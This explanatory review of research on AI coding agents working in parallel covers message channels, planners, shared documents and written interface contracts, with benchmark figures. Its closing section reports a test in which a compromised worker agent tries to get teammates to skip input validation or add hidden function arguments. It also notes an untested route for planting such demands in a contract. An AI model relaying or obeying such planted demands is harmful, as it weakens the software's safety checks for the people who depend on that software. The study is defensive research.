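CooperBench (Khatua and colleagues) was the first large test of agents that can talk while they code. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents each add a feature to the same code. The features are compatible, but the researchers' patches for them conflict in 77% of the tasks. Each agent edits its own copy, sees only its own feature, and can message the other at any time. A message appears in the recipient's next prompt.

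The researchers then merge the two patches and run the tests for both features. If Git reports a conflict, they first try keeping both sides' lines, then try resolving it with a small model. In the single-agent baseline, one agent is assigned both features. The table gives success rates calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with messages |
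|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The paper's summary reports a 25% success rate for pairs of either leading model. Based on the counts, both models had a little over 40% fewer successes when two agents shared the work.

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without a message channel, which made almost no difference to how many tasks they solved. GPT-5 solved 27.9% either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with messages. The messages did prevent textual conflicts. Counting only ordinary Git merges, GPT-5 solved 20.4% of the tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But the later merge steps could repair many of the same conflicts, so the advantage disappeared.

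The agents' instructions may explain part of this. The prompt required each agent to prevent merge conflicts and recommended giving exact files and line numbers, but it included no instruction to agree on names, default values or behaviour. The pair described earlier, which settled who would edit which lines but never discussed the values, roughly followed the prompt. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but the changes they describe were also aimed mostly at merge conflicts.

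Khatua and colleagues attributed 26% of the failed runs they reviewed to breakdowns in the agents' conversation, separate from the broken promises and ignored plans described earlier. In one run, an agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" The partner didn't answer, and both continued with assumptions that might not match.

The ignored plans are harder to explain, since the agent had received them. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes models wary of claims they can't check. If one agent reports a new function at line 50, its partner may look at line 50 of its own copy, find nothing, and write code as if the function didn't exist. This hypothesis suggests that agents should send each other something checkable, such as the function's exact signature.

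Pairs of agents that avoided conflicts tended to plan early. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where the first message contained a plan and 51% of runs where it didn't. In some successful runs, one agent offered two complete ways to divide the work and the other picked one, so the division was unambiguous.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop would be expected if each new agent brought another feature. If every feature had an independent 83% chance of working, the rates would be 69%, 57% and 47%. The measured rates fell faster, so the extra agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

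### Separate requests for the same code

Agents in CooperBench know they have a partner, but Mediratta and colleagues studied agents whose users make separate requests and may not know about each other. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests from 11 projects. The first request in each pair comes from an existing set of real programming tasks. The researchers wrote the second themselves or had GPT-5.6 Sol write it, and they checked every pair by hand.

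In the 70 complementary pairs, the two results need a shared interface. One pair concerns Vuls, a program that scans computers and network equipment for security flaws. The first request is to recognise a certain brand of network switch and output its standard hardware name. The second is to use that hardware name to choose the right software names, so for this switch each change is of little use without the other.

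In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests need changes to the same lines. For example, the `isidentifier` function in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, checks whether text is a valid variable name. One request makes its rules stricter, and the other adds an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. A single function can do both, but merging two separately written versions doesn't produce that function.

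Every pair has a solution that satisfies both users, so "contradictory" is a rather strong word. The benchmark tests agents that have incomplete information, not agents whose users want incompatible things.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 35 complementary and 50 contradictory pairs. Cost is the amount of text processed, weighted by price, relative to one agent given both requests.

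| Arrangement | Complementary pairs solved | Cost | Contradictory pairs solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 60% | 1.21 | 26% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, with messages | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, with synchronisation | 71% | 1.43 | 22% | 1.63 |
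| Parallel, with messages and the other's request | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |
| One hand-off | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two turns each | 80% | 1.49 | 50% | 1.88 |
| A planner with two sub-agents | 77% | 1.18 | 58% | 1.58 |

Agents that coordinate by messages can write to each other and check for replies at any time. Synchronisation uses the same channel, but agents are instructed to exchange plans before starting, after each significant change and before finishing. In a hand-off, the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code.

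Dividing the work lowered the success rate far more on contradictory pairs than on complementary ones. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain the drop. In another condition, each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request. Each agent's patch passed its own tests in 98% of contradictory pairs, but the combined code passed in only 38%. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests solved 98%.

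There are so few pairs that one complementary pair accounts for almost three percentage points, so small differences between the rows mean little. Mediratta and colleagues also ran six combinations of harness and open-weight model on all 155 pairs. When agents worked in parallel, average success fell from 72% to 53% on complementary pairs and from 60% to 19% on contradictory ones. Messages raised the parallel results to 66% and 24%, so they seem to help somewhat.

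### Why the messages helped so little

In 58% of the failures among contradictory pairs, each patch worked alone but no merge of the two worked. Git almost always reported a conflict, so these failures were visible. Complementary pairs are closer to silent interface drift, since 53% of their failures were interface mismatches that merged cleanly.

Most conversations covered the shared code (88% of contradictory and 76% of complementary ones), and most reached a concrete agreement (59% and 74%, respectively). Timing was a bigger problem than content. Most agents sent their first message before editing anything, but recipients left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21–23% before making their own first edit.

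Agents had to run a command to see their messages. They usually did so at the beginning of their work, when there was often nothing to read yet, and at the end, when the code was finished. A harness could deliver each message automatically, as CooperBench's does. But CooperBench's agents did no better with messages than without, so automatic delivery is unlikely to be enough by itself, though newer models might make better use of it.

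On contradictory pairs, 61% of the runs in which agents reached a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those conflicted runs succeeded. Two agents can agree on a design and then both write it, causing a conflict when they use different variable names or quotation marks. They also needed to agree on which of them would write the contested function.

Among the parallel arrangements, giving each agent the other's request word for word and telling each to solve both requests worked best. In the contradictory runs, 85% of these conversations assigned the contested code to one owner, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to under a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The 29% figure is weak evidence because only about seven of the 48 conversations didn't assign an owner, which means about two successful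 runs.

The rise in overall success from 20% to 56% is the stronger evidence, although these agents also knew more about what the result had to do. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, so a single agent did all the work, as in the single-agent baseline, but with extra messages.

This method gives each agent more to read as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents, each would have to read 99 other requests, most of them irrelevant to its own work. The principals must also be willing to share their plans, and the accounting firm might not want the shop to read its instructions for Billing.

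### Taking turns

A single hand-off raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 57% to 77% on complementary pairs and from 16% to 54% on contradictory ones, at about the same cost as having the agents work in parallel without communicating. The gain on complementary pairs could be due to chance, since there were only 35 of them, but all six open-weight combinations improved significantly on both kinds of pair. They averaged 60% on contradictory pairs, the same as a single agent given both requests.

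When agents worked on the Ansible pair in parallel, one rewrote the body of `isidentifier` while the other added the new option to the old body. When they took turns, the second agent found the stricter rules already in the function and added the option to them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved this pair in every turn-taking arrangement and in none of the parallel ones. The second agent needs no message because it can read the interface in the finished code. Similarly, the agents in STALE usually adapted to a change once they had an accurate description of it.

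A second turn for each agent added 33–59% to the cost of a single hand-off without clearly improving the results.

The main danger of turn-taking is that the second agent undoes the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs. Sequential runs with an overwrite succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 55% for those without one.

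Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents were shown the edit history, which the researchers had expected to prevent them. The transcripts suggest that agents who saw someone else's recent edits often mistook them for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as part of the existing program and built on them.

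Turn-taking becomes too slow with many agents because each must wait for those ahead of it, as in a merge queue that tests one change at a time. A hundred half-hour tasks done in sequence take more than two days. Only agents whose changes affect each other need to take turns, but someone has to identify them first.

Many teams already use a version of the hand-off. When a patch fails in a merge queue, its author updates it against the latest code and tries again. ParallACT doesn't let agents repair the merged result, so its parallel figures are probably lower than those a team with a merge queue and good tests would get on the same pairs.

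### One planner for all the work

If one person is responsible for all the tasks, a planner can decide which agents need to wait. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describe a system with one manager and several engineers, all of them AI agents:

1. The manager divides the project into units of work and notes which units depend on which.
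2. It assigns units that are ready. A unit is ready when every unit it depends on is finished and merged.
3. Each engineer works in its own copy of the code, tests the result and commits it.
4. The manager merges the commit. If there is a conflict, the engineer fetches the latest code and resolves it.
5. The manager updates its plan and assigns the next units.

Under this rule, the Billing agent would start only after the new Orders record was in the shared code, so that it could read the real field names. Each dependent task waits for the one it relies on, and only independent tasks run in parallel. Files with circular dependencies go to the same engineer, since none of them could come first.

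Geng and Neubig tested the system on reproducing the code for research papers, with two engineers, and on writing Python libraries, with four. Cost and time are relative to a single agent.

| Task | Model | Score with one agent | Score with a manager | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| Papers | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
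| Papers | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Libraries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Libraries | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Libraries | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |

Scores rose every time, but so did running time, which is disappointing for parallel work. The manager merges commits one at a time, and engineers have to test their work before each merge. The paper's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points are both for MiniMax 2.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each task. The groups also had more steps than the single agent, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because doubling the single agent's step limit changed its scores very little.

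Giving each engineer agent its own copy of the code also helped. When engineers running Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared one copy and the manager only told them to stay out of each other's files, the score on papers fell to 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's score.

Adding more agents soon stopped helping the system. On libraries, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four. On papers, using more than two barely helped. The manager has to track everyone's progress, and with more engineers it divides the work into smaller pieces that need more merging.

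The engineers also depend on the manager's plan. In one of two runs on a library named minitorch, the manager assigned the file `autodiff.py`, which much of the library needs, and 34.3% of the tests passed. In the other run, the manager never assigned that file, and 8.7% passed, about half of what a single agent achieved.

ParallACT's planner was not allowed to edit code itself, which made its job harder in one respect. With Claude Opus 4.8, it did nearly as well as a single agent given both requests. With the open-weight models, it averaged 59% on complementary pairs and 46% on contradictory pairs. Both averages are well below the single agent's, but on contradictory pairs the planner did far better than agents working in parallel.

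In either system, the planner must receive every request. Mediratta and colleagues point out that thousands of people may make requests in a large codebase, so a central planner would become a bottleneck, and work would stop if it failed. The shop and the accounting firm have a more basic problem, since neither can assign work to the other's agent.

### A thousand agents without a planner

A group can also do without a planner if the agents choose their own tasks. The largest experiment of this kind, in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), used up to 1,024 agents. Every agent receives the same instructions, apart from an identifying number. Each one picks a task, announces it, writes and tests the code, merges it into the shared version and picks another.

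The agents share a Git repository, a message service and a log of short notes. They use the notes to claim tasks, record facts or warn that an approach has failed. Direct messages and new notes appear automatically in the next result an agent gets from any of these services, so they don't go unread as messages did in ParallACT.

Zhan and colleagues gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild each of five large programs. The agents could run the original program but not read its code. The average share of hidden tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128.

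The researchers tried 1,024 agents only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats. One agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%, so most of the gain came from the first 128 agents. Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

Some agents settled interfaces themselves. On GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, a group of eight announced a common interface for modules and then wrote separate commands to fit it. In larger groups, some agents specialised in merging, so integration was again a separate job, but many agents did it instead of one. In the group of 1,024, an agent with code to merge could ask several of these integrators for help, hand its code to the first one that replied and cancel the other requests.

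These are examples from the agents' records, and Zhan and colleagues don't count how often interfaces failed or compare the system with a central planner. The task was also favourable, because all the agents wanted the same result and could resolve any disagreement about the program's behaviour by running the original. The shop and the accounting firm have no existing program they can run to find out how a new discount should work.

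An agent can directly read only the latest 2,000 notes in the shared log, which is about two per agent in the largest group. It has to search for older notes, and an agent that doesn't know about an interface change has little reason to search for it.

### Watching a shared document

Messages and notes describe changes that the recipient can't see yet. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) replaces the agents' separate copies with one shared document, where up to five agents write and see each other's edits almost immediately. An agent that needs a function can look up the name another agent has just given it.

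First, one agent writes an outline of the program and marks each missing part as a task. The other agents then claim tasks like this:

1. An agent finds a task that nobody has claimed and writes its own name beside it.
2. It waits 50 milliseconds for other claims to arrive.
3. It reads the name again. If two agents claimed the task, the system keeps only one name.
4. If its own name is still there, it starts work. Otherwise it looks for another task.

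Pugachev's proof that two agents can never both win the same task assumes that every copy of the document already agrees when an agent checks. In the paper's measurements, half of all updates took at least 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty took 200 or more. Two agents could therefore each find their own name on a task and both start it, though a longer wait before checking would make this rare.

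No merge failed in 600 runs on six small web programs, because the shared document's software always combines the text somehow. The combined program could still be wrong, for instance when two agents both defined the same thing or used different types for one value. Pugachev looked through 60 runs and estimated that 5–10% had such conflicts. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones without explaining how they fit that estimate, so the true rate is unclear.

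Parallel agents finished a noughts-and-crosses game 21% faster than agents working one after another, but took 39% longer on a program that displays how algorithms work, for which they also wrote almost three times as much code. Pugachev points out that parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six programs. This is a generous way to measure speed, since nobody asked for the extra code and its quality scores were lower.

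Watching everything scales poorly because every edit goes to every agent. If each agent edits at the same rate, doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of notifications. Pugachev recommends three to five agents, and the paper's figures for larger groups are projections.

A shared document also exposes unfinished work, so an agent may copy a name that its author changes a minute later. STORM, a system that Zhan and colleagues describe briefly, has agents share a workspace but checks each edit as an agent writes it. It detects edits based on outdated code, which are one of the main causes of drift.

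### Whether stronger models still gain from working together

All these methods add overhead, which is harder to justify if one agent could do the whole job. Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 260 combinations of models and ways of organising them on six benchmarks. According to Mediratta and colleagues, Kim's team found that the benefit of collaboration depends on the task's structure and can shrink as individual agents become more capable. A better agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, but a group still has to divide the work and merge the results.

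Geng and Neubig's results only partly fit this. On the paper tasks, the weakest model gained the most from the manager and the strongest gained the least. On the library tasks, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 4.7 started less than one point apart, but one gained 15 points and the other gained four.

In the Agensh experiments, a much stronger model's results were still improving slightly at 1,024 agents, which seems to suggest the opposite. But a single agent could not have rebuilt those programs in six hours. As models improve, one agent can finish larger projects in the time available, so the project size at which dividing the work becomes worthwhile probably rises too.

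This helps a principal decide whether to use one agent or several, but it is less useful when requests come from different principals. The accounting firm can't hand its request to the shop's agent just because that agent could do both jobs.

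## Whether a written contract can replace communication

Messages between coding agents have helped less than one might expect, and no central planner has authority over both the shop and the accounting firm. A written contract might avoid both problems. If the shop and the firm agree on the record for an order, each can direct its own agent, and the two agents never need to exchange messages. Parnas hoped for much the same among groups working on well-chosen modules.

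The argument for relying on a contract alone has four premises:

1. Agents need to agree only on what crosses the boundary between their components.
2. Somebody can write all of that down before the work starts.
3. A program can check each component against the contract, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.
4. Every revision of the contract reaches everyone who relies on the old version.

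If all four premises are true, agents can work separately and their components will still fit together. But a contract may cover the wrong things, leave out necessary ones, go unchecked or go out of date, so each premise needs its own test.

### Agreeing only on the boundary

If agents need to agree only on what crosses a boundary, people who work on different components should rarely need to coordinate. We can check this against two large commercial projects that Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) studied in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*. One was a data storage system that 114 developers in eight teams built over 39 months. The other was car software that 380 developers in 37 teams built over 65 months. In both projects, each component belonged to a single team.

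The researchers used records of past changes to work out who needed to coordinate. Suppose Ana edits the file `orders`, Ben edits `invoice` and Cleo edits `layout`. In earlier tasks, `orders` and `invoice` changed together 12 times, `invoice` and `layout` changed together five times, and `orders` and `layout` never did. Ana and Ben therefore need to coordinate, and so do Ben and Cleo, but Ana and Cleo don't. For any two developers i and j, the need is

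CR(i, j) = Σ TA(i, k) × TD(k, l) × TA(j, l), added up over all files k and l.

TA(i, k) records whether developer i changed file k, and TD(k, l) is the number of times files k and l have previously changed together. Congruence is the share of developer pairs needing to coordinate that have a way to do so, such as being on the same team. If Ben and Cleo share a team and Ana is on another, congruence is one half.

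Files with higher congruence were less likely to have faults that turned up after release or, in the car project, in late testing. In the storage project, moving from the lowest to the highest team congruence (0.16 to 0.42) was associated with an 18.6% lower estimated probability of such a fault. In the car project, congruence ranged much more widely, from 0.01 to 0.89, but the estimated probability was only 7.6% lower. Tasks with higher congruence also took less time. In the storage project, where the researchers could read developers' chat and task comments, files had fewer faults when the people who needed to coordinate had talked there.

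These are correlations, and the study didn't measure how good the written interfaces were, so teams with excellent contracts might have managed without talking. But giving every component one owner did not remove the need to coordinate across teams. The researchers had earlier found that files changing together predicted these needs better than calls and shared data in the code did. A contract that lists only functions and their arguments would probably miss some of what these developers had to agree on.

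Coordination needs also kept changing. In an average month, a developer on the storage project needed to coordinate with about 27 people, three of whom were new since the month before. A developer on the car project needed to coordinate with about 26, five of them new. In both projects, the share of needs that fell inside one team declined over time, so the original division into components fitted the work less and less. In the storage project, the 18 developers who made half of all the changes became good at reaching the right people in other teams, while most of their colleagues did not.

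AI agents provide some evidence for the premise. In *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents built Python projects from written descriptions. An agent writing one file saw only short summaries of the files it depended on, with their function names, types and stated rules. Supplying the full source code instead lowered the average score by 0.28 points out of 100, a difference well within chance. The agents apparently lost nothing by not seeing inside each other's files. However, the score measured how closely a project's structure resembled the original's, so it can't show whether the software worked equally well.

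### Writing it down before the work starts

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured what happens as a specification leaves more choices open. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class, a group of functions that share some data. Two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a program pasted the halves together. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class.

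Each task had four versions of its specification. For example, the two fuller versions required one function to add a job to the `job_listings` list, while the two sparser ones gave the agents at most the description "Publish positions". The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
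| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and arguments only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

A fuller specification helped a great deal, but it helped a single agent about as much as a pair, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 30 to 35 points. This initially seems to count against contracts, since the pair remained far behind even with the best specification.

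But Chacón Sartori designed the experiment to make agreement difficult. One agent had instructions to store data as lists and the other to store it as dictionaries, and neither could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. The single agent could see the constructor and had no such instructions. Without the opposite instructions, the two agents might well have chosen the same structure without discussing it, because copies of the same model would normally have similar habits.

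A further experiment on 50 tasks separated some of these effects. When both agents could see the constructor, they passed 56.6% of the tests on average across the four specifications, compared with 41.2% when they couldn't. A single agent that could see it passed 72.3%. Chacón Sartori treats the remaining gap of about 16 points as the effect of working independently. That seems too strong, because the two agents still had opposite instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

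Parnas would also have objected to how the work was divided. Both agents' functions depended on the choice between a list and a dictionary, which is the sort of decision one module should hide from the others. It is as if the shop had asked two agents to write half of Orders each. Orders and Billing share only a record, so a contract between them has much less to cover.

Chacón Sartori then tried to rescue the failed combinations. On 53 tasks, two agents had each written half of a class from names and arguments alone, and a third agent had to merge the halves into a working class.

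| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and arguments only | 52.7% |
| Names and arguments, plus a list of conflicts | 52.7% |
| The full specification | 88.9% |
| The full specification, plus a list of conflicts | 82.3% |

A program produced the list of conflicts by comparing the two halves. Knowing that one half used a list and the other a dictionary did not help an agent that didn't know which was right. With the full specification, the merging agent did as well as a single agent writing the class from scratch (88.3%).

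The third agent may have written much of the class from scratch, since the scores don't measure how much of the two halves it kept. Either way, one agent again had to understand the whole class, which partly undoes the division of work. The result supports writing good specifications, but it doesn't show that two agents with a good specification can do without a third. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, and the main one was repeated with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and newer agents might follow a specification more faithfully when it contradicts their habits.

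Even a careful author can leave something out of a contract, because some needs appear only when somebody writes the code. *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a contract from a user's short request, another checks it, and several others write the software in parallel. For a game about fighting planes, the contract gave the player's plane a position and a health value. The agent that wrote the collision code also needed the plane's size, so it assumed the plane had a width and a height. The agent that wrote the plane's code followed the contract and included neither.

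Both agents had behaved reasonably. The fault was in the contract, which omitted the width and height. A reviewing agent compared the two pieces of code, added these dimensions to the contract, and sent the plane back for repair.

Research on organisations supports the same conclusion. According to Cataldo and Herbsleb, formal rules and plans suit work whose dependencies are known in advance, while direct conversation suits highly interdependent work. Software work is often highly interdependent at the beginning. A contract that agents correct as they work is therefore more realistic than one that is complete on the first day, but somebody then has to keep it consistent with the code.

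### How AECP puts a contract to work

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, in which agents can't send each other messages. They can only file structured records, which the harness acts on by fixed rules.

The researchers had first examined 104 runs of an agent team that used ordinary messages, and had an AI model label every step. By the model's count, 22% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) went to rework after agents had made incompatible decisions. A further 27% went to looking up information that another agent had already found.

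A contract in AECP works like this:

1. A leading agent divides the program into modules, notes which depend on which, and assigns them to workers.
2. Each worker declares the interface of its module, including the names, how to call them and what they return.
3. The harness turns the declaration into a stub, a placeholder with the right names and arguments. The stub sits where the finished module will go, so other workers can already write code that imports it.
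4. Workers register the names they rely on.
5. When a worker submits a module, the harness compares the code with the latest contract. If it can prove a mismatch, it rejects the module, and the worker has to repair the code or revise the contract.
6. After a revision, the harness notifies every worker that registered for a changed name. None of them can finish until they have read the new contract and registered again.

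An AECP stub stops with an error if a worker runs it. Because it returns no values, it can't mislead anyone about them, unlike the out-of-date stub in Billing's tests.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three sets of tasks. Each task was to write a whole Python project from a written description. They compared AECP with a single agent and with two other teams, one whose workers exchanged free-form messages and one in which a central manager merged the workers' results, as in Geng and Neubig's system. All three teams had three workers, the same plan and the same division of work.

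| Arrangement | Average share of tests passed | AECP's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| AECP | 52.1% | |
| One agent | 47.1% | 10.6% |
| Team with a central integrator | About 48% | 8.5% |
| Team with free messages | About 41% | 28.2% |

AECP was also 16.5% faster than the team using free messages and 24.9% faster than the team with an integrator. It used 46% more tokens than one agent.

AECP's gain over free messages is large partly because the team using free messages passed fewer tests than one agent working alone. AECP's gain over one agent also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP scored 70% and one agent 71% on one set of tasks, and 68% and 65% on another. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When the leading agent could choose the size of its team, it chose a single worker for 39 of 104 tasks. This cut the average time by 19% and left the score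 unchanged.

It is hard to say how much of AECP's gain comes from its contracts, because the system also removes messages and adds a second kind of record for useful findings. For example, if a worker discovers that the function `getUserProfile` returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, it files a note, which the harness shows to any worker that later opens the related code. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of tasks, the harness delivered about 42 notes per task, and an AI model judged that the recipients used 36% of them.

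These notes are a form of communication, so AECP does not test contracts alone. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues added the notes first and then the contracts. The contracts reduced the workers' token use by 13%, but this comparison did not measure correctness. They also did not try contracts and free messages together, which would show whether conversation still adds anything once agents have a contract.

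### Checking the code without trusting its author

In the same runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness found a contract violation in 54% of tasks and rejected 16% of submissions. Agents evidently depart quite often from interfaces that they or other agents declared. The harness's checks don't depend on agents doing what they promised, as the agreements in CooperBench do.

The check reads the code but doesn't run it. Suppose the contract promises that an object will have a list named `errors`, and the submitted code creates only one named `_problems`. The harness can see this in the text of the program and rejects it. For each promise, the check has three possible results:

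- **Pass:** it made the comparison and found no mismatch.
- **Fail:** the code proves that there is a mismatch.
- **Abstain:** the text of the code doesn't settle the question.

The check abstains, for example, when a function returns something that another function built, or when the code doesn't state its types. A module passes as long as nothing fails, so it may still contain unchecked promises. The check also ignores default values, so it would miss a change like the new privacy default in GitHub's MCP server.

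It cannot check behaviour at all, so it would miss both the switch to cents and the out-of-date price in the cache. Xue and colleagues leave behaviour to the workers' own tests, so the other agents again have to trust the component's author.

A worker can also get a rejected module accepted by changing the contract to fit it. Sometimes that is right, as it was for the plane's width and height. But the check then shows only that the code and the contract agree, so the consumers still have to judge whether the new contract suits them.

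CodeTeam checks behaviour by running the code. A testing agent writes temporary tests from the contract and the requirements, then sends failures back to the file's owner. It approved 282 of 520 projects. Approved projects passed an average of 55.2% of the hidden tests, compared with 40.0% for rejected ones, so approval was some evidence that a project worked but far from a guarantee.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeTeam on a sample of 24 tasks with parts of it removed. The share of tests passed fell by 7.2 percentage points without the testing agent and the repairs it prompted, and by 5.3 points without the contract, though the second drop was just short of statistical significance. Testing the combined code was at least as useful as having a contract, and the two seem to serve different purposes.

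CodeTeam's overall advantage is small. It passed 48.2% of the tests on 104 tasks, while a single agent that Wang and colleagues gave about the same computing time passed 45.8%. No system in the comparison fully completed any task. All of them used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, so the absolute scores matter less than the differences.

Contract-Coding shows most clearly how a project can match its contract and still not work. Lin and colleagues tested it on five games, using the older model GPT-4o. On one of them, a plane game, the score fell from 100% to 65% when they removed the contract, partly because agents forgot some tasks. The largest, a dungeon exploration game, needed at least 15 files. It always had the required structure, and nearly all the connections between its files were correct. It scored 90% for starting without a crash, but 20% for responding to the player and 30% for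 following its own rules.

### Getting revisions to everyone who relies on them

In 62% of the AECP tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, at least one revision changed something that another worker had registered for. A fixed contract would have caused trouble in many of these tasks. They were new projects with a single plan and a handful of agents, so revisions are probably at least as common in larger systems.

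The three systems deliver revisions at different times.

| | Contract-Coding | CodeTeam | AECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the contract | One agent drafts it and another checks it | Four agents propose designs and a fifth picks one | A leader plans the modules and workers declare their interfaces |
| What a worker builds against | The whole contract | Summaries of the files it depends on | Contracts and stubs |
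| Main check | Comparison with the contract, plus a reviewing agent | Tests by a testing agent | Comparison with the contract, without running the code |
| When a revision arrives | After every agent in the current round has finished | After the file's owner has finished it | At once, and the worker must read it before finishing |

In Contract-Coding, agents that work in the same round can't see each other's revisions until they have all finished. Any mismatch must then be repaired, as with the plane. One advantage of the delay is that the system can combine all the proposed revisions. If one agent adds a width and another adds a colour, it keeps both, whereas a simpler system might let the later edit erase the earlier one. This doesn't help if one agent defines `total` in euros and another defines it in cents.

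CodeTeam updates its summaries whenever an agent finishes a file. When Wang and colleagues froze the summaries at their first version, the structural score fell by 2.1 points, a clear effect. The share of tests passed fell by 3.4 points, but with only 24 tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

AECP has the strictest rule, since a worker can't finish without opening the revised contract, whereas agents in ParallACT often left messages unread. But an AECP worker can still open the contract, register again and leave its code unchanged, much as some agents in CooperBench ignored their partners' plans. A harness could catch some of these failures by running the consumer's tests against the provider's finished code after each revision.

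The rule also protects only consumers that have registered, a limit it shares with Pact's broker. Within one project, a harness could find most unregistered consumers by searching the code for imports. It couldn't search the accounting firm's code, which is private.

The shop's harness also could not stop the firm's agent from finishing, because Billing is already running and the firm has its own harness. When agents have separate principals, the shop needs methods such as expand and contract in addition to a notice about the revision.

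### What a contract leaves unsettled

When one harness controls all the agents and they share a plan, a contract with rules like AECP's can probably replace most of their conversation about names, arguments and data shapes. Agents and their principals will still have other matters to discuss.

A written contract can't resolve a disagreement about what the parties want. Suppose a shop wants to delete customers' e-mail addresses after 30 days to protect their privacy, and another firm wants to keep them for payment reminders. They could write either arrangement into a contract and have a program check it, but neither the interface nor good coding by their agents can settle which one to choose. The shop and the firm have to negotiate, or somebody with authority over both has to decide.

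The experiments provide little evidence about real disagreements. AECP, CodeTeam and Contract-Coding all start from one description of one product, and even ParallACT's contradictory tasks have solutions that satisfy both users. A contract is still useful after a real disagreement, because it records what the two sides agreed and lets each check that the other keeps to it.

A contract can also fix a decision before anyone knows enough to make it. CodeTeam creates every file in the contract before any agent writes code, and doesn't let the agents add more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a hindrance if the design lacks an essential module. A contract can specify too much as well, as Parnas did when he set the order of a list that he could have left unspecified.

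To avoid early guesses, AECP instructs the leading agent to list most functions by name and kind only, leaving out how to call them. If the agent is unsure how some shared data is structured, it should record only that the modules share the data, so that the worker writing the module can decide the structure. This seems sensible, but it probably leads to more revisions, and it works only because the harness can deliver them quickly.

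Consumers also come to rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down, as Hyrum's law predicts. AECP's workers share one workspace, so a worker can read another's finished module and notice that it returns the newest purchase first. If the worker relies on that order, it has no name under which to register the dependency. When the order changes, the contract stays the same and no notice goes out. A longer contract could specify the order, but its author would have to guess which of a module's many behaviours somebody will depend on.

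The last problem is deception. Agents in a team routinely get legitimate compatibility requests, so an attacker who controls one agent may be able to steer the others by inventing one, such as a claim that two modules will work together only if another agent switches off a safety check.

Xue and colleagues built 20 such cases, in which a compromised worker had instructions to pass a harmful request on to its teammates. Some requests were to skip input validation, and others were to add a hidden argument to a function. With free messages, the request reached another worker in 19 cases, and a worker carried it out in eight. With AECP, it reached no other worker.

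That result is limited because the compromised worker tried to send a message, and AECP has no messages. The researchers note that they did not test an attacker who writes the demand into a contract or the shared code. A contract might even be a better place for the demand, since the harness would make every registered consumer read the revision before finishing, and the hidden argument would pass the check because the contract declared it.

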